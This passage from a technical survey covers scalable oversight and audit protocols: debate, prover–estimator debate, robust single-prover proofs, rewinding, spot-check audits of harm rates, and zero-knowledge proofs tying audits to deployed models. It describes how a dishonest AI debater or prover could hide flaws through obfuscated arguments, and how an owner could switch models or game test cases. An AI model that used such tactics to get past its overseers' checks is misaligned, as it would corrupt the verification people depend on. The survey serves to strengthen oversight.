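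Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved in 2025 that no protocol with a single prover can handle every task of this kind. The contract example shows why. One unfair clause makes the claim false, and the lawyer can't tell from the other clauses where it is. A lawyer who reads 100 clauses at random misses it 90% of the time, whatever the prover says.

### Debate between two provers

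Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed adding a second prover in 2018. In a *debate*, Alice claims that every clause in a contract is fair, and Bob, who wants to prove her wrong, points to one that isn't. The lawyer judging the debate reads only that clause. When a claim is more complicated, the debaters break it into smaller claims, choose one they disagree on, and continue until the human judge can settle what is left.

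Irving and his co-authors proved that debate can settle every question that a single prover can in Shamir's theorem, which are the questions solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Their result also relativizes. Any such question can be written as a game in which the first player can force a win exactly when the answer is yes. The debaters play the game, and the judge only has to look at the final position, which may include a question for a human.

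The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that one of them argues for the truth. In 2024, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a *doubly efficient* debate in which an honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge may need just one human verdict. But the debaters have to write out the complete argument in steps that a human could judge, and this argument can be extremely long.

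Without that requirement, a dishonest debater can hide a flaw where nobody can find it. Beth Barnes described these *obfuscated arguments* in 2020, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates them with an example about prime numbers. Let x be the product of two very large primes. Alice claims that x is prime, divides the numbers that could be its smaller factor into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. A fast test shows both debaters that x is not prime, so they know that one of the ten claims is false. To find out which, her opponent Bob would have to factor x, and no known classical algorithm does this efficiently. If he guesses, he will probably pick a range that has no factor, and Alice will win.

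### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' answer, which first appeared in 2025, is to let Bob state how unsure he is. One round goes as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, divides the current claim into a few smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true, and how their errors might go together.
3. Alice picks a claim for the next round and predicts whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low.
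4. Alice gains points if the next round shows an error in the direction she predicted, and loses points if the error is in the other direction. In the last round, a human verdict replaces Bob's estimate.

In the example with primes, Bob says that one of the ten ranges contains a factor, and gives each range a 90% chance of containing none. Alice doesn't know which range contains the factor, so she cannot gain much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, using somewhat more computation than Alice, can always produce estimates that she cannot, on average, distinguish from the truth.

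The same move can also hurt an honest Alice. If she has ten true claims that must all hold, a dishonest Bob can again give each one 90% and insist that one of them is false. He is badly wrong about the conclusion but only ten percentage points off on each claim, so Alice earns little for exposing him. The protocol therefore guarantees a win for an honest prover only if the argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most p, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρp, however the errors are correlated. For ten claims that must all hold, ρ is 10.

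Arguments from many separate pieces of evidence are often more stable. Suppose Alice claims that a drug works because 66 of 99 studies support it, and everyone agrees that a majority is enough. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to reverse the majority, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4, although there are 99 smaller claims.

The protocol may reject a true claim if Alice has only unstable arguments for it. Instability does not help a false claim pass, because the soundness proof does not assume that the argument is stable. An honest Alice can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(r+1) after r rounds. If she is right on only some questions, her average reward is at most that amount times the share she gets right, plus a small error η.

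The guarantee holds on average over questions, so the verdict on any particular one may be wrong. Bob's best strategy can depend on Alice's, so training would have to let him keep adapting to her. The size of his computation includes a factor of q·2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims per round. This factor is about ten billion when q is 10. The first version of the theorem defined stability in a way that did not support the proof, and three of the authors corrected the theorem for the July 2026 version. In its list of open problems, AISI adds that the proof needs Alice to estimate probabilities accurately and that debaters can no longer offer counterarguments.

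### One prover and a robust task

Chen and colleagues go back to a single prover because they doubt that two AI models would have equal abilities, or that one of them would be truthful. Since no protocol works for all tasks, they restrict the tasks.

An *oracle circuit* represents a task as a network of AND, OR and NOT gates, plus oracle gates that each stand for a yes-or-no question to the human judge. The circuit is *ε-robust* if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the judge's answers change. If later questions depend on earlier answers, the definition allows those questions to change too.

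For example, a larger version of the drug review might have 99 studies, each with 99 analyses, and each analysis might involve 99 choices that an expert can judge to be reasonable or not. A majority decides at every level, so the full review takes 99³, or 970,299, judgements. If every vote is at least 66 to 33 in one direction or the other, reversing the conclusion means reversing at least 17 studies, at least 17 analyses in each of those studies, and at least 17 judgements in each of those analyses. That makes at least 4,913 judgements, so ε is about 0.5%.

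When the questions don't depend on earlier answers, the protocol has four main steps:

1. The prover carries out the task and lists every question for the judge, with its answer.
2. The prover and verifier run an *interactive proof of proximity*, which rejects if the list is far from every list that leads to the claimed result. The verifier needs to see only about 1/ε entries, and it can choose them all at the end.
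3. The verifier asks the prover for those entries, puts each question to the human judge, and rejects if the judge's answer differs from the prover's.
4. The prover shows, with an ordinary doubly efficient proof, that the task really calls for those questions.

Steps 3 and 4 force the prover to reveal entries from the true list. If the claimed result is false, robustness means that the true list differs from every list that would support the claim in more than a fraction ε of its entries, so the proof of proximity very likely fails.

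Follow-up questions make this harder. A lawyer might first say whether a clause is ambiguous and then, if it is, which reading a court would adopt. The second question depends on a human answer, so an ordinary proof cannot cover step 4. Chen and colleagues sort the questions into k levels and run a further proof of proximity for each level. But such a proof shows only that some list close to the true one explains the prover's entries. There may be many such lists, and the prover could choose among them after seeing what the verifier asks for. To prevent this, the prover must send a short checksum of each level's list at the start and show that later entries match it.

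This protocol is a proof, not just an argument. It needs about k/ε human judgements, ignoring logarithmic factors. The verifier's other work can be substantial, since its running time for a circuit with ℓ oracle gates and a longest path of D gates includes a term of about kεℓD. The protocol takes about kD rounds.

Chen and colleagues also give an argument that requires less work. The prover commits to the whole list with a hash tree, which fixes a long text with one short value. It then gives a short cryptographic argument that the committed list leads to the claimed result. The verifier picks about 1/ε random entries, asks the prover to reveal them, and checks them with the human judge. The number of rounds is constant, and the number of judgements no longer depends on k. The guarantee would fail if a dishonest prover could find two lists with the same hash value.

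In the drug review, if the conclusion is false, at least 0.5% of the answers must be wrong, and a verifier who checks 600 answers at random has about a 95% chance of finding a wrong one. The expert therefore makes 600 judgements instead of 970,299.

For tasks that are not robust, Chen and colleagues give an argument that needs only one query to the oracle, if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all the questions and another that encodes all the answers. The verifier compares them at one random point, which is enough because two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points. Any database can be extended to such a polynomial, but evaluating it at a random point generally takes a pass through the whole database. A human judge has no such extension, so this result doesn't help with the contract.

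Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is natural where people make mistakes, and suggest achieving it by asking several people the same question. This protects against individual mistakes, but it wouldn't save the lawyer any reading. If nine people judge each of the 1,000 clauses, changing five of the 9,000 answers is enough to reverse the verdict on one clause and therefore on the contract. ε is then 1/1,800, so the protocol needs more judgements than there are clauses.

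### Rewinding the prover

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, use the fact that an AI model, unlike a human witness, can be made to forget a question. Whoever runs the model can save its state, ask a question, then restore the saved state and ask a different one.

This replaces the hash tree. The prover works out its long list of answers but doesn't send it. Each time the verifier needs an entry, it returns the prover to the point where it had just completed the list and asks for that entry alone. The prover cannot adapt its answer to the verifier's other questions, so it does no better than if it had written the list down in advance.

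The task must again be ε-robust, and the number of human judgements is again about 1/ε, or 600 for the same confidence in the spot checks of the drug review. The protocol reduces computing time. After reading the circuit once, the verifier's running time depends on ε and the lengths of the input and output, and hardly at all on the size of the circuit. The honest prover's running time is proportional to the size of the task. The protocol uses no cryptography and is sound against provers with unlimited computing power, as long as the verifier can rewind them. The guarantee fails if a prover can store information outside the saved state. A buyer who can use a model only through the seller's website can't rule this out, so the method suits a developer that checks its own models, or a verifier that controls the machine running the model.

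Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with an image classifier in place of the human judge. The task was to decide by majority vote which handwritten digit an image shows, with each vote based on only six pixels. For tasks of up to 67 million votes, the verifier typically consulted the classifier about 76 times, with less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a false result. In the largest tasks, the verifier took an eighth as long as a direct count, while the prover took about 60 times as long. A clear majority of this kind is also easy to estimate from a random sample of votes without a prover, so the test shows that the protocol runs fast, but not that it helps with tasks that need a prover.

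### A debate that penalises fragile arguments

Three of the authors who corrected prover–estimator debate, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, went on to design a simpler protocol with Brown-Cohen. In Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Alice again divides her claim into smaller ones and says which of them are true. Bob then has two options:

- He can show that her conclusion is too *sensitive*, meaning that a few wrong answers could reverse it. Alice then loses at once.
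- Otherwise, he picks one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities that he calculates from the structure of her argument, and the debate continues on that claim.

The measure of sensitivity is *fractional block sensitivity*, which is equivalent to the parameter ρ in prover–estimator debate. If this sensitivity is at most ρ and Alice's conclusion is false, Bob randomly picks a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ. After r rounds, the human judge therefore sees a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^r.

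In the drug review, suppose Alice claims exactly 66 out of 99 at each level. If her conclusion is false, at least 17 of the 66 studies she relies on don't support it, so Bob picks one of those with probability at least 17/66. After three rounds, the chance of reaching a judgement she got wrong is at least (17/66)³, or about 1.7%. Repeating the debate 175 times gives about 95% confidence and takes 175 expert judgements. The single-prover protocols need 600 judgements because they check answers from the whole list, whereas Bob checks only the answers Alice's conclusion depends on.

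The two approaches also behave differently when the vote is close. Suppose only 49 of the 99 studies support the drug. A single prover can get a false majority by misrepresenting one study, which takes as few as 289 wrong answers. The 600 checks would have only about a 16% chance of finding a wrong answer. Chen's and Guan's protocols exclude this case by assuming that the task is robust, but the verifier may be unable to confirm this. In the new debate, Alice would lose if she claimed that only 50 of the 99 studies support the drug. With ρ limited to 4, she has to claim at least 66, so at least 17 of her claims are false.

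| Protocol | Human judgements | Sound against | Soundness relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, proof | k/ε | Any prover | A robust task |
| Chen and colleagues, argument | 1/ε | Provers with limited computing power | A robust task and a secure hash function |
| Guan and colleagues | 1/ε | Any prover that the verifier can rewind | A robust task |
| Li and colleagues | ρ^r | Any strategy of Alice's | A Bob who follows the rules |

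Li and colleagues' guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. Honesty is the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does. Bob doesn't have to find the flaw or even know whether there is one. For a rule as simple as a majority vote, a trusted program could replace him. Alice can choose how to divide her claim as the debate proceeds, while Chen and colleagues need the whole circuit in advance.

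Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol limited to questioning human judges can do much better. If the argument is fixed and its final questions all differ, Bob and the judge together need on the order of ρ^r human judgements, or at least about 50 in the drug review. The doubly efficient debate of 2024 needs only one human judgement from the judge, but its debaters would have to write out all 970,299 steps. If every step of an argument must hold, ρ equals the number of steps, so the new debate saves nothing.

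### When the judges are wrong

All of these protocols treat the judge's answers as correct by definition. Robustness gives some protection against human error, since a few random slips by the expert would not change the outcome of the drug review. But if many of the studies share a subtle statistical mistake that experts always overlook, the protocol certifies the wrong conclusion even though the prover reports the experts' answers faithfully and every check passes.

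*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) therefore separates what the protocol proves from the claim that the task gives safe results when real people answer its questions. Asking more people can deal with random errors, but it doesn't help if they all make the same mistake.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that such mistakes are common in research on AI alignment, where many tasks lack clear standards of success. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, they warn that debate may fail on these tasks because nobody has a good way to combine pieces of evidence that depend on one another. If all 99 studies used the same patients, for example, a majority vote would count them as 99 separate pieces of evidence. A protocol can verify the vote, but people still have to decide whether voting is a sensible way to combine the studies.

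Experiments on how well judges perform have had mixed results. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods seemed to succeed. They report in *Confirmation Bias* that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is more encouraging about human judges, but it is evidence against replacing them with weaker models to save money.

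*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can choose which true facts to present and how to frame them. The judge may then reach the right answer but still come away with a slanted view that affects later decisions.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study a different kind of human error. In their model, the claim has a definite truth value and the human is the verifier, who may carry out a check incorrectly. If a correctly executed check passes a false claim with probability at most q, and the person executes it correctly with probability at least c, then a false claim passes with probability at most

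1 − c(1 − q).

Their main example is a conference organiser who checks randomly chosen requirements of a schedule, such as that no speaker has to be in two places at once. Suppose there are 100 requirements and the organiser has at least a 95% chance of getting each check right. A schedule with one conflict could pass each check with probability up to 99.05%, so the organiser needs 314 passes to limit the risk of accepting it to 5%. But a single failed check leads to rejection, and the organiser may mistakenly fail a requirement that is met. A perfect schedule is therefore only guaranteed a 0.95^314 chance of passing all 314 checks, or about one in ten million.

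A review can succeed if each check is more informative. Zhang and colleagues give the example of checking the product of two large tables of numbers. A well-known random test exposes a wrong product at least half the time and is much easier than redoing the multiplication. They assume that someone who redoes the multiplication gets it right with probability 93.8%, so the risk of accepting a wrong product could be as high as 6.2%. Five random tests take the same total effort and reduce this bound to 3.3%, and a correct product still passes with probability at least 91%. The assumed reliability figures are illustrative and were not measured in people.

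### Whether training finds the winning strategy

The theorems about debate show that an honest debater can win, but not that training will produce one. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that earlier theory largely ignores this question, even though debate is meant to be a way of training models. In their model, the debaters don't know how the judge decides. They answer and debate a series of questions, learning only the judge's verdict on each and never the correct answer.

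A proposer can then win debates while giving wrong answers. In one of Lechner and colleagues' examples, the proposer loses only 1.5 debates on average, yet has a one-in-four chance of always giving the wrong answer, because the opponent never makes the objection that would expose the error. The opponent tries to keep its losses low in the worst case, but in that case it loses every debate whatever it does, so training does not favour good objections over bad ones. Lechner and colleagues fix this example by not counting debates that the opponent could not have won.

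Even with that correction, opposing debaters in another example can get half of the questions wrong, while two debaters that cooperate to learn the judge's standards make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore cooperative training. But their cooperating debaters both aim to find the right answer, and debate is meant to get correct answers from models that may not aim to give them.

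Wrong verdicts are also more harmful here than in standard online learning, where the learner sees the correct label after each prediction and k wrong labels add only about k mistakes in the long run. Lechner and colleagues show that for some sets of possible judges, k wrong verdicts can force on the order of D·k mistakes, where D is the maximum number of mistakes cooperating debaters would make with a perfect judge. If D is 20 and the judge is wrong in 1% of debates, the debaters could answer roughly 20% of the questions wrongly, ignoring constants, however long they train.

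## Auditing rates of error, unfairness and harm, 2025–2026

The protocols for human judgement verify the result of one large task, such as the review of a contract. A regulator may instead want to know how often a model goes wrong. Suppose a company claims that at most 2% of its chatbot's outputs are harmful. A trained person may need several minutes to judge one output, and the company can pay for many more judgements than the regulator can. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) presents protocols in which the model's owner, as the prover, does most of the judging and an auditor, as the verifier, rechecks a small part of it.

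This goal is more modest than PAC verification. The claim doesn't cover how well other models would do, so an auditor could check it alone by judging enough random outputs. The owner's help only reduces how many outputs the auditor has to judge.

### Criteria that reduce to averages

The rate of harmful outputs is the average answer to a yes-or-no question over random inputs, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Couteau and colleagues show that many other audit criteria reduce to a few averages of this kind:

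| Criterion | What the auditor needs to know | Averages |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often the answer is wrong | 1 |
| Harmlessness | How often the output is harmful | 1 |
| Average-case robustness | How often a small random change to the input changes the answer | 1 |
| Calibration at a stated risk of 30% | How often the model states this risk, and how often it does so and the event happens | 2 |
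| Demographic parity between two groups | Each group's share of all applicants, and the share who belong to the group and get approval | 4 |

For example, suppose 20% of a lender's applicants belong to group A, and 12% of all applicants belong to group A and get a loan. The approval rate in group A is then 12/20, or 60%. The auditor computes the rate for group B in the same way and compares the two.

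Small errors in these averages can greatly change the comparison. If the auditor knows the 20% and the 12% only to within one percentage point, the approval rate could be anywhere from 52% to 68%. The problem is worse for small groups. If a group makes up 5% of applicants, the auditor needs averages accurate to about 0.05 points to find its approval rate to within about one point. Sampling applicants directly from that group avoids this problem.

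Average ratings also fit this scheme. If people rate outputs from one to five stars, the auditor picks a random number from 1 to 5 for each output and asks whether the rating is at least that high. The share of yes answers is, on average, one fifth of the mean rating.

The robustness criterion covers only random changes to the input. An attacker who looks for the worst possible change may succeed much more often.

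### The spot check

An audit needs some tolerance, because distinguishing a rate of 2% from one of 2.0001% would take an enormous sample. Suppose the audit must accept if the true rate of harmful outputs is 2% or less, must reject if it is above 3%, and may do either in between. The difference between the two limits is the *tolerance gap* g, here 0.01.

The simplest protocol that Couteau and colleagues describe has four steps:

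1. The auditor draws random inputs and sends them to the owner.
2. The owner runs the model on all of them, has people judge the outputs, and returns the list of verdicts.
3. The auditor rejects if the list contains too many harmful outputs to support the claim.
4. The auditor picks some entries at random and judges those outputs itself. It rejects if any verdict differs from the owner's.

The owner evaluates on the order of 1/g² cases and the auditor on the order of 1/g. With g = 0.01, that is 10,000 cases for the owner and 100 for the auditor, ignoring constants.

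The auditor needs to recheck only a few cases because the owner can't change the total much without changing many entries. Suppose the sample contains 13,000 inputs, and the auditor rejects in step 3 if the listed rate is above 2.25%. If the true rate is above 3%, the sample very probably contains at least 2.75% harmful outputs, or about 358. To pass, the owner can list at most 292, and so has to mislabel at least 65 outputs, or 0.5% of the list. As in the drug review, 600 random checks then find at least one wrong entry with probability 95%. Including the chance of an unlucky sample, a model with a true rate above 3% passes at most about 10% of the time.

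The number of judgements this saves depends on the rate. An auditor alone could tell 2% from 3% with similar reliability by judging about 2,600 outputs, so the owner's help saves roughly three quarters of the judgements. Estimates of rates near 50% vary more from sample to sample, and an auditor alone would need about 27,000 judgements to tell 50% from 51%. With the owner's help, 600 rechecks would still be enough if the owner evaluated a larger sample.

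Couteau and colleagues prove that these orders of growth are the best possible. A model that is harmful slightly too often may differ from an acceptable one on only about a fraction g of inputs, so an auditor who rechecks far fewer than 1/g inputs would probably miss all the differences. The two parties together also need about 1/g² evaluations, because an auditor working alone could play both parts. An earlier protocol, in *Doubly Sub-linear Interactive Proofs of Proximity*, needed about 1/g³ evaluations from the honest prover, or a million for g = 0.01.

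The owner can also avoid sending the whole list by stating the total number of harmful outputs and the totals for the first and second halves of the list. The auditor picks one half at random, the owner splits that half again, and so on until a single output remains, which the auditor judges. If the first total is wrong, at least one half also has a wrong total, so the error can persist down to the last output. For 13,000 outputs, this takes about 14 splits. The auditor repeats the procedure about 1/g times, and the parties exchange far less data than with a full list when g is small.

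### Real and generated inputs

Couteau and colleagues count the inputs the auditor collects separately from the outputs it judges. This matters because real conversations or patient records can be hard to obtain. With real data, the auditor judges only a few of the outputs but has to collect the whole sample itself, because an owner who supplied the inputs could pick harmless ones.

Interaction cannot remove this requirement. Suppose anyone can see from an input whether the output will be harmful, so judging takes no effort. The auditor then only has to find out whether 2% or 4% of real inputs lead to harmful outputs. If the true figure is 4%, a dishonest owner can send the same messages an honest owner would send if it were 2%, so the auditor's own inputs must be enough to tell the two cases apart. For rates well away from 0 and 100%, that takes on the order of 1/g² inputs.

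An auditor needs fewer inputs to test an owner's claim that harmful outputs never occur, because one harmful output refutes it. If the true rate is above 1%, 300 random inputs will produce at least one harmful output with probability 95%, and the auditor can run this test without the owner's help.

The situation changes if a public program generates the inputs. Such a generator turns a string of random bits into a test case, for example a made-up conversation. A short seed can determine all the strings, so the auditor never has to produce or send the full sample. It runs the generator only for the cases that it rechecks. With g = 0.01, the numbers compare as follows, ignoring constants:

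| | Real inputs | Generated inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs the auditor collects or generates | 10,000 | 100 |
| Outputs the auditor judges | 100 | 100 |
| Outputs the owner judges | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Population the result applies to | Real users | The generator's output |

The last row describes a serious limitation. If the probability of every event differs by at most τ between generated and real inputs, the rate of harmful outputs also differs by at most τ. With τ = 0.01, a chatbot that is harmful on 3% of generated inputs could be harmful on 4% of real ones. The protocol does not measure τ, and bounding it can take a great deal of real data.

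Claims about small groups are even more sensitive. Couteau and colleagues show that if a group makes up a share β of the generated inputs, a rate within the group can differ from the real one by up to 2τ/(β − τ). For a group of 5% and τ = 0.01, this bound is 50 percentage points. A fairness certificate for such a group could therefore be nearly worthless even if the generator looks accurate overall. This is a practical concern because synthetic data tend to be least accurate for minorities.

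### One evaluation for many auditors

Generated inputs also let several auditors share the owner's work. The parties first fix the model, the generator and the audit criteria, then take the seed from a later public event, such as a lottery draw. Everyone can reconstruct the same test cases from that seed, and nobody could have prepared the model for them. Couteau and colleagues suggest a lottery because anyone able to control the result would profit more from winning it than from rigging the audit.

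The owner evaluates these cases once and can publish its verdicts. Each auditor then chooses which verdicts to recheck, and must keep the choice secret until the owner can no longer change them.

The same cases can serve several criteria. To certify k criteria at once, with probability δ that the sample misrepresents any of them, the bound on the number of cases is

8 ln(2k/δ)/g².

For δ = 5%, going from one criterion to 100 multiplies this number by only 2.25. The model needs to run only once on each case, although people may have to judge its output separately for each criterion. The parties must choose the criteria before the draw, because an owner who chose them afterwards could pick those on which the model happened to do well.

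A sample of real inputs is harder to share, because a trusted auditor would have to collect and publish it, and everyone else would have to believe that it was representative.

### When the owner and the auditor disagree

In the spot check, the auditor rejects if even one verdict differs. This is too strict if people do the judging. If the owner's judges and the auditor's judges honestly disagree on 0.4% of outputs, 600 rechecks have a 91% chance of producing at least one disagreement, so the auditor would reject most honest owners.

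Couteau and colleagues therefore let the auditor count disagreements and reject only if there are too many. They call the bound on average disagreement κ. For yes-or-no verdicts, the two sides' judges may differ on any outputs, as long as the share on which they differ is at most κ.

A dishonest owner can exploit genuine disagreement. Suppose the rate is 3% according to the owner's judges but only 2.6% according to the auditor's, because κ = 0.004 and the auditor's judges are more lenient. To claim 2%, the owner needs a list that differs from the auditor's verdicts on only 0.6% of outputs. An honest owner's list may differ on 0.4%. The auditor therefore has to tell a disagreement rate of κ from one of g − κ, and the gap between them is

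g − 2κ,

which is 0.002 here. The auditor now needs on the order of g/(g − 2κ)² rechecks and the owner 1/(g − 2κ)² evaluations. That is 2,500 and 250,000, compared with 100 and 10,000 when the judges always agree.

With constants included, telling 0.4% from 0.6% with 95% confidence takes more than 13,000 rechecks, about five times as many judgements as the auditor would need to measure the harm rate itself with its own judges. The protocol instead certifies the rate according to the owner's judges, whom the auditor cannot consult. An auditor that trusts its own judges more has little reason to use the protocol in this case.

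If κ is more than half of g, no protocol for yes-or-no verdicts can work, however many outputs the parties judge, because the auditor's verdicts could be the same whether the owner's claim was true or false. For example, if two teams of judges may disagree on 5% of outputs, an audit that consults one team cannot certify the other team's rate to better than about ten percentage points. The protocol assumes a value for κ and does not check it. Clearer instructions for judges could reduce κ, but that may be difficult for contested questions about safety or offensiveness.

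Some disagreement is easier to handle when judges give ratings. Suppose two judges always score an output within 0.1 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. Couteau and colleagues give a version that counts only differences larger than 0.1. In an example with a gap of about 0.21, this reduces the auditor's work from about 2,100 evaluations to 100, ignoring constants.

In *Interactive Proofs with Noisy Data* (September 2026), Noga Amit, Guy Rothblum and Shafi Goldwasser independently studied random errors in both proofs of proximity and PAC verification. The prover and the verifier each see their own noisy version of the data, and the noise is persistent, so querying the same entry again gives the same error. The interactive Goldreich–Levin protocol does not tolerate such differences between the two versions.

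As Couteau and colleagues summarise the results, proofs of proximity with noisy data exist for every property in the class NC if the honest prover sees clean data and the parties know the noise rate. NC contains the problems that many parallel processors can solve very quickly. Outside these conditions, some properties in NC have no such proof, under a standard cryptographic assumption. A company with carefully checked labels could therefore convince an auditor who has cheap, error-prone ones, but a company with error-prone labels could not always convince an auditor who has carefully checked ones. The random noise in this model is milder than the disagreement that Couteau and colleagues allow, which may fall on exactly the cases that help a dishonest owner, but Amit, Rothblum and Goldwasser cover a much wider range of properties.

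### Tying the audit to the deployed model

All of these audits assume the model stays fixed. An owner who could change the model after the lottery draw could train it to behave well on the test cases, or pass the audit with one model and serve customers another.

If the owner publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights before the draw, it can no longer make such a switch. The owner can then prove that any given output came from running the committed weights on the given input. A *zero-knowledge* proof reveals nothing else, so the weights stay secret. Most of these systems are arguments in the strict sense.

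*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) gives the example of a lender that keeps its credit-scoring model secret but proves that its scores come from the version an auditor approved. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a broader scheme called ZkAudit. The provider first commits to its training data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later ask for other facts about the data or the model, and the provider proves each one.

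Proofs of individual outputs have become affordable for medium-sized language models. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports that one graphics processor takes 92.5 seconds to prove that Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 32 billion parameters, processed a sequence of 4,096 tokens correctly. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation and costs about 6.4 cents. At these rates, proofs for the 600 rechecked outputs would cost about $38 and take 15 hours on one processor.

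The same method can check the deployed model. Suppose a company secretly uses a cheaper model for 1% of its customers' requests. If a regulator picks 300 past answers at random and asks for proofs, there is a 95% chance that at least one answer came from the cheaper model. The proofs would cost the company about $19. The company must commit to its answers before it learns which ones the regulator will pick.

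Proving times vary widely between systems. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proofs for the much smaller GPT-2 models took between 104 and 526 seconds on ordinary processors, for only 16 tokens of text. The owner must also make a commitment once per model, which takes about 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters in the system of Liang and colleagues.

Sable does not hide the weights. Solberg estimates that repeated use would reveal a secret model after about 20,000 proofs, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve, a 2026 system from Anthropic, hides the weights. It has proved outputs of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 16 billion for each token. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that proving takes about 71 to 93 times as long as the model normally needs to read the same text.

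Both systems prove the output of a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary floating-point results can change slightly from one run to the next. In Solberg's test on Qwen2.5-32B, this version's most likely next token matched the original model's at 86.3% of positions. A company that wants its proofs to cover what customers receive therefore has to serve the whole-number version.

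Song's alternative leaves the normal model in place. The provider commits to its weights, hidden instructions and number formats, and proves only a random sample of the computing steps behind each answer, allowing for small rounding errors. This makes the guarantee much looser. With the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and stay within the stated limits. Reducing this share to 10% requires about 6.6 times as many samples. Song's complete tests so far cover models with up to 4 billion parameters.

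*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also saves work by sampling. For the small language model TinyLlama, its method proves the first and last of the computation's 47 parts and a random five of the 45 in between, which takes 22% as long as a full proof. If a provider tampers with only one of those 45 parts, the sample has a 1/9 chance of including it, so the method is better at detecting a wholesale switch to a cheaper model than a small, targeted change.

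### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof that a particular model produced an answer does not show whether the answer is good. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes certificates showing that a secret model is accurate or fair on a given test dataset. Such a certificate covers only that dataset, and an owner who saw the data in advance could have trained the model on them. Drawing the test data at random after the owner has committed to a model solves this problem, which is why the statistical and cryptographic protocols work best together.

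When some audits have to use an existing dataset, it matters what the model was trained on. Zero-knowledge proofs of entire training runs are still too slow for large models. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a faster substitute that records a fingerprint of the model after each training step and replays a random selection of steps. It lengthened the training of a 2-billion-parameter model by at most 19%. A verifier with access to the training data can use the record to check whether the trainer used or left out a particular example. The fast version relies on a program that runs on the trainer's own computers, and assumes the trainer cannot tamper with it.

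Commitments could also reduce disagreement between judges. If the owner and the auditor agree to use the same automatic grader, κ is zero. The grader may be a *reward model*, which scores outputs and is usually used to train other models. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that proves a score came from a committed reward model and belongs to the stated request. For reward models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, a proof takes 50 to 206 seconds to produce and 2 to 5 seconds to check.

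The audit certifies how often the reward model used as a grader classifies an output as harmful. If the reward model fails to flag a certain kind of harm, the owner and the auditor will both miss it, even though every proof is valid. Liao and colleagues say that their system does not prove that the reward model is well trained, unbiased or aligned.

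## Which hardness assumptions the guarantees need, and how they stand in 2026

When an audit combines a spot check with a committed model, the statistical guarantee from the spot check holds even if the owner has unlimited computing power. The cryptographic commitment protects the auditor only as long as the owner can't find two sets of weights that commit to the same short value, and nobody has proved that finding them is hard.

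In some theorems, a hardness assumption limits what a cheating prover can do. In others, it is evidence that a task is hard, such as learning a model without help or detecting a planted flaw. Many results need no hardness assumption. The main ones compare as follows:

| Result | What it guarantees | Hardness assumption | If the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC verification of thresholds and intervals | An accepted model is close to the best in its class | None | – |
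| Interactive Goldreich–Levin protocol | An accepted model is nearly as good as the best sparse function | None | – |
| The need for a prover in that protocol | The verifier could not efficiently learn the model alone | LPN | The verifier may not need the prover |
| Spot-check audit of a fixed model | The rate of errors or harm is within the limit | None | – |
| Certificate for an algorithm without random choices | The model meets the algorithm's goal on the user's data | None | – |
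| Certificate for an algorithm with random choices | The same | A public hash function behaves like a random one | A learner may be able to choose favourable "random" bits |
| Chen and colleagues' argument about human judgements | A large, robust task has the claimed result | Nobody can find two lists with the same hash value | A false result may pass |
| Proof that a committed model gave an answer | The company did not switch models | Secure hash functions or hard discrete logarithms, depending on the system | The company may be able to switch models |
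| Repair of planted flaws | The seller's choices barely affect the repaired answers | None | – |
| Undetectable flaws of 2022, with the model's weights visible | No efficient test reveals the flaw | Learning with errors | Buyers may be able to detect these flaws |
| Limits of defence for circuits | No efficient defender can recognise the trigger | One-way functions and obfuscation | An efficient defence may exist |

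"None" means only that a result needs no computational hardness assumption. These results still depend on other conditions, such as fixed labels for the Goldreich–Levin protocol and structured true labels for the repairs.

Ngo and Kim's certificates for algorithms with random choices treat a hash function as perfectly random. This is a stronger assumption than that some problem is hard, because no real hash function is random. In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov constructed a false statement that a widely studied proof system accepts when the prover derives the verifier's challenges from a hash function. Their method works for every choice of hash function, although it uses a specially built computation. The interactive version of the proof system, in which the verifier chooses the challenges, is not vulnerable to this attack.

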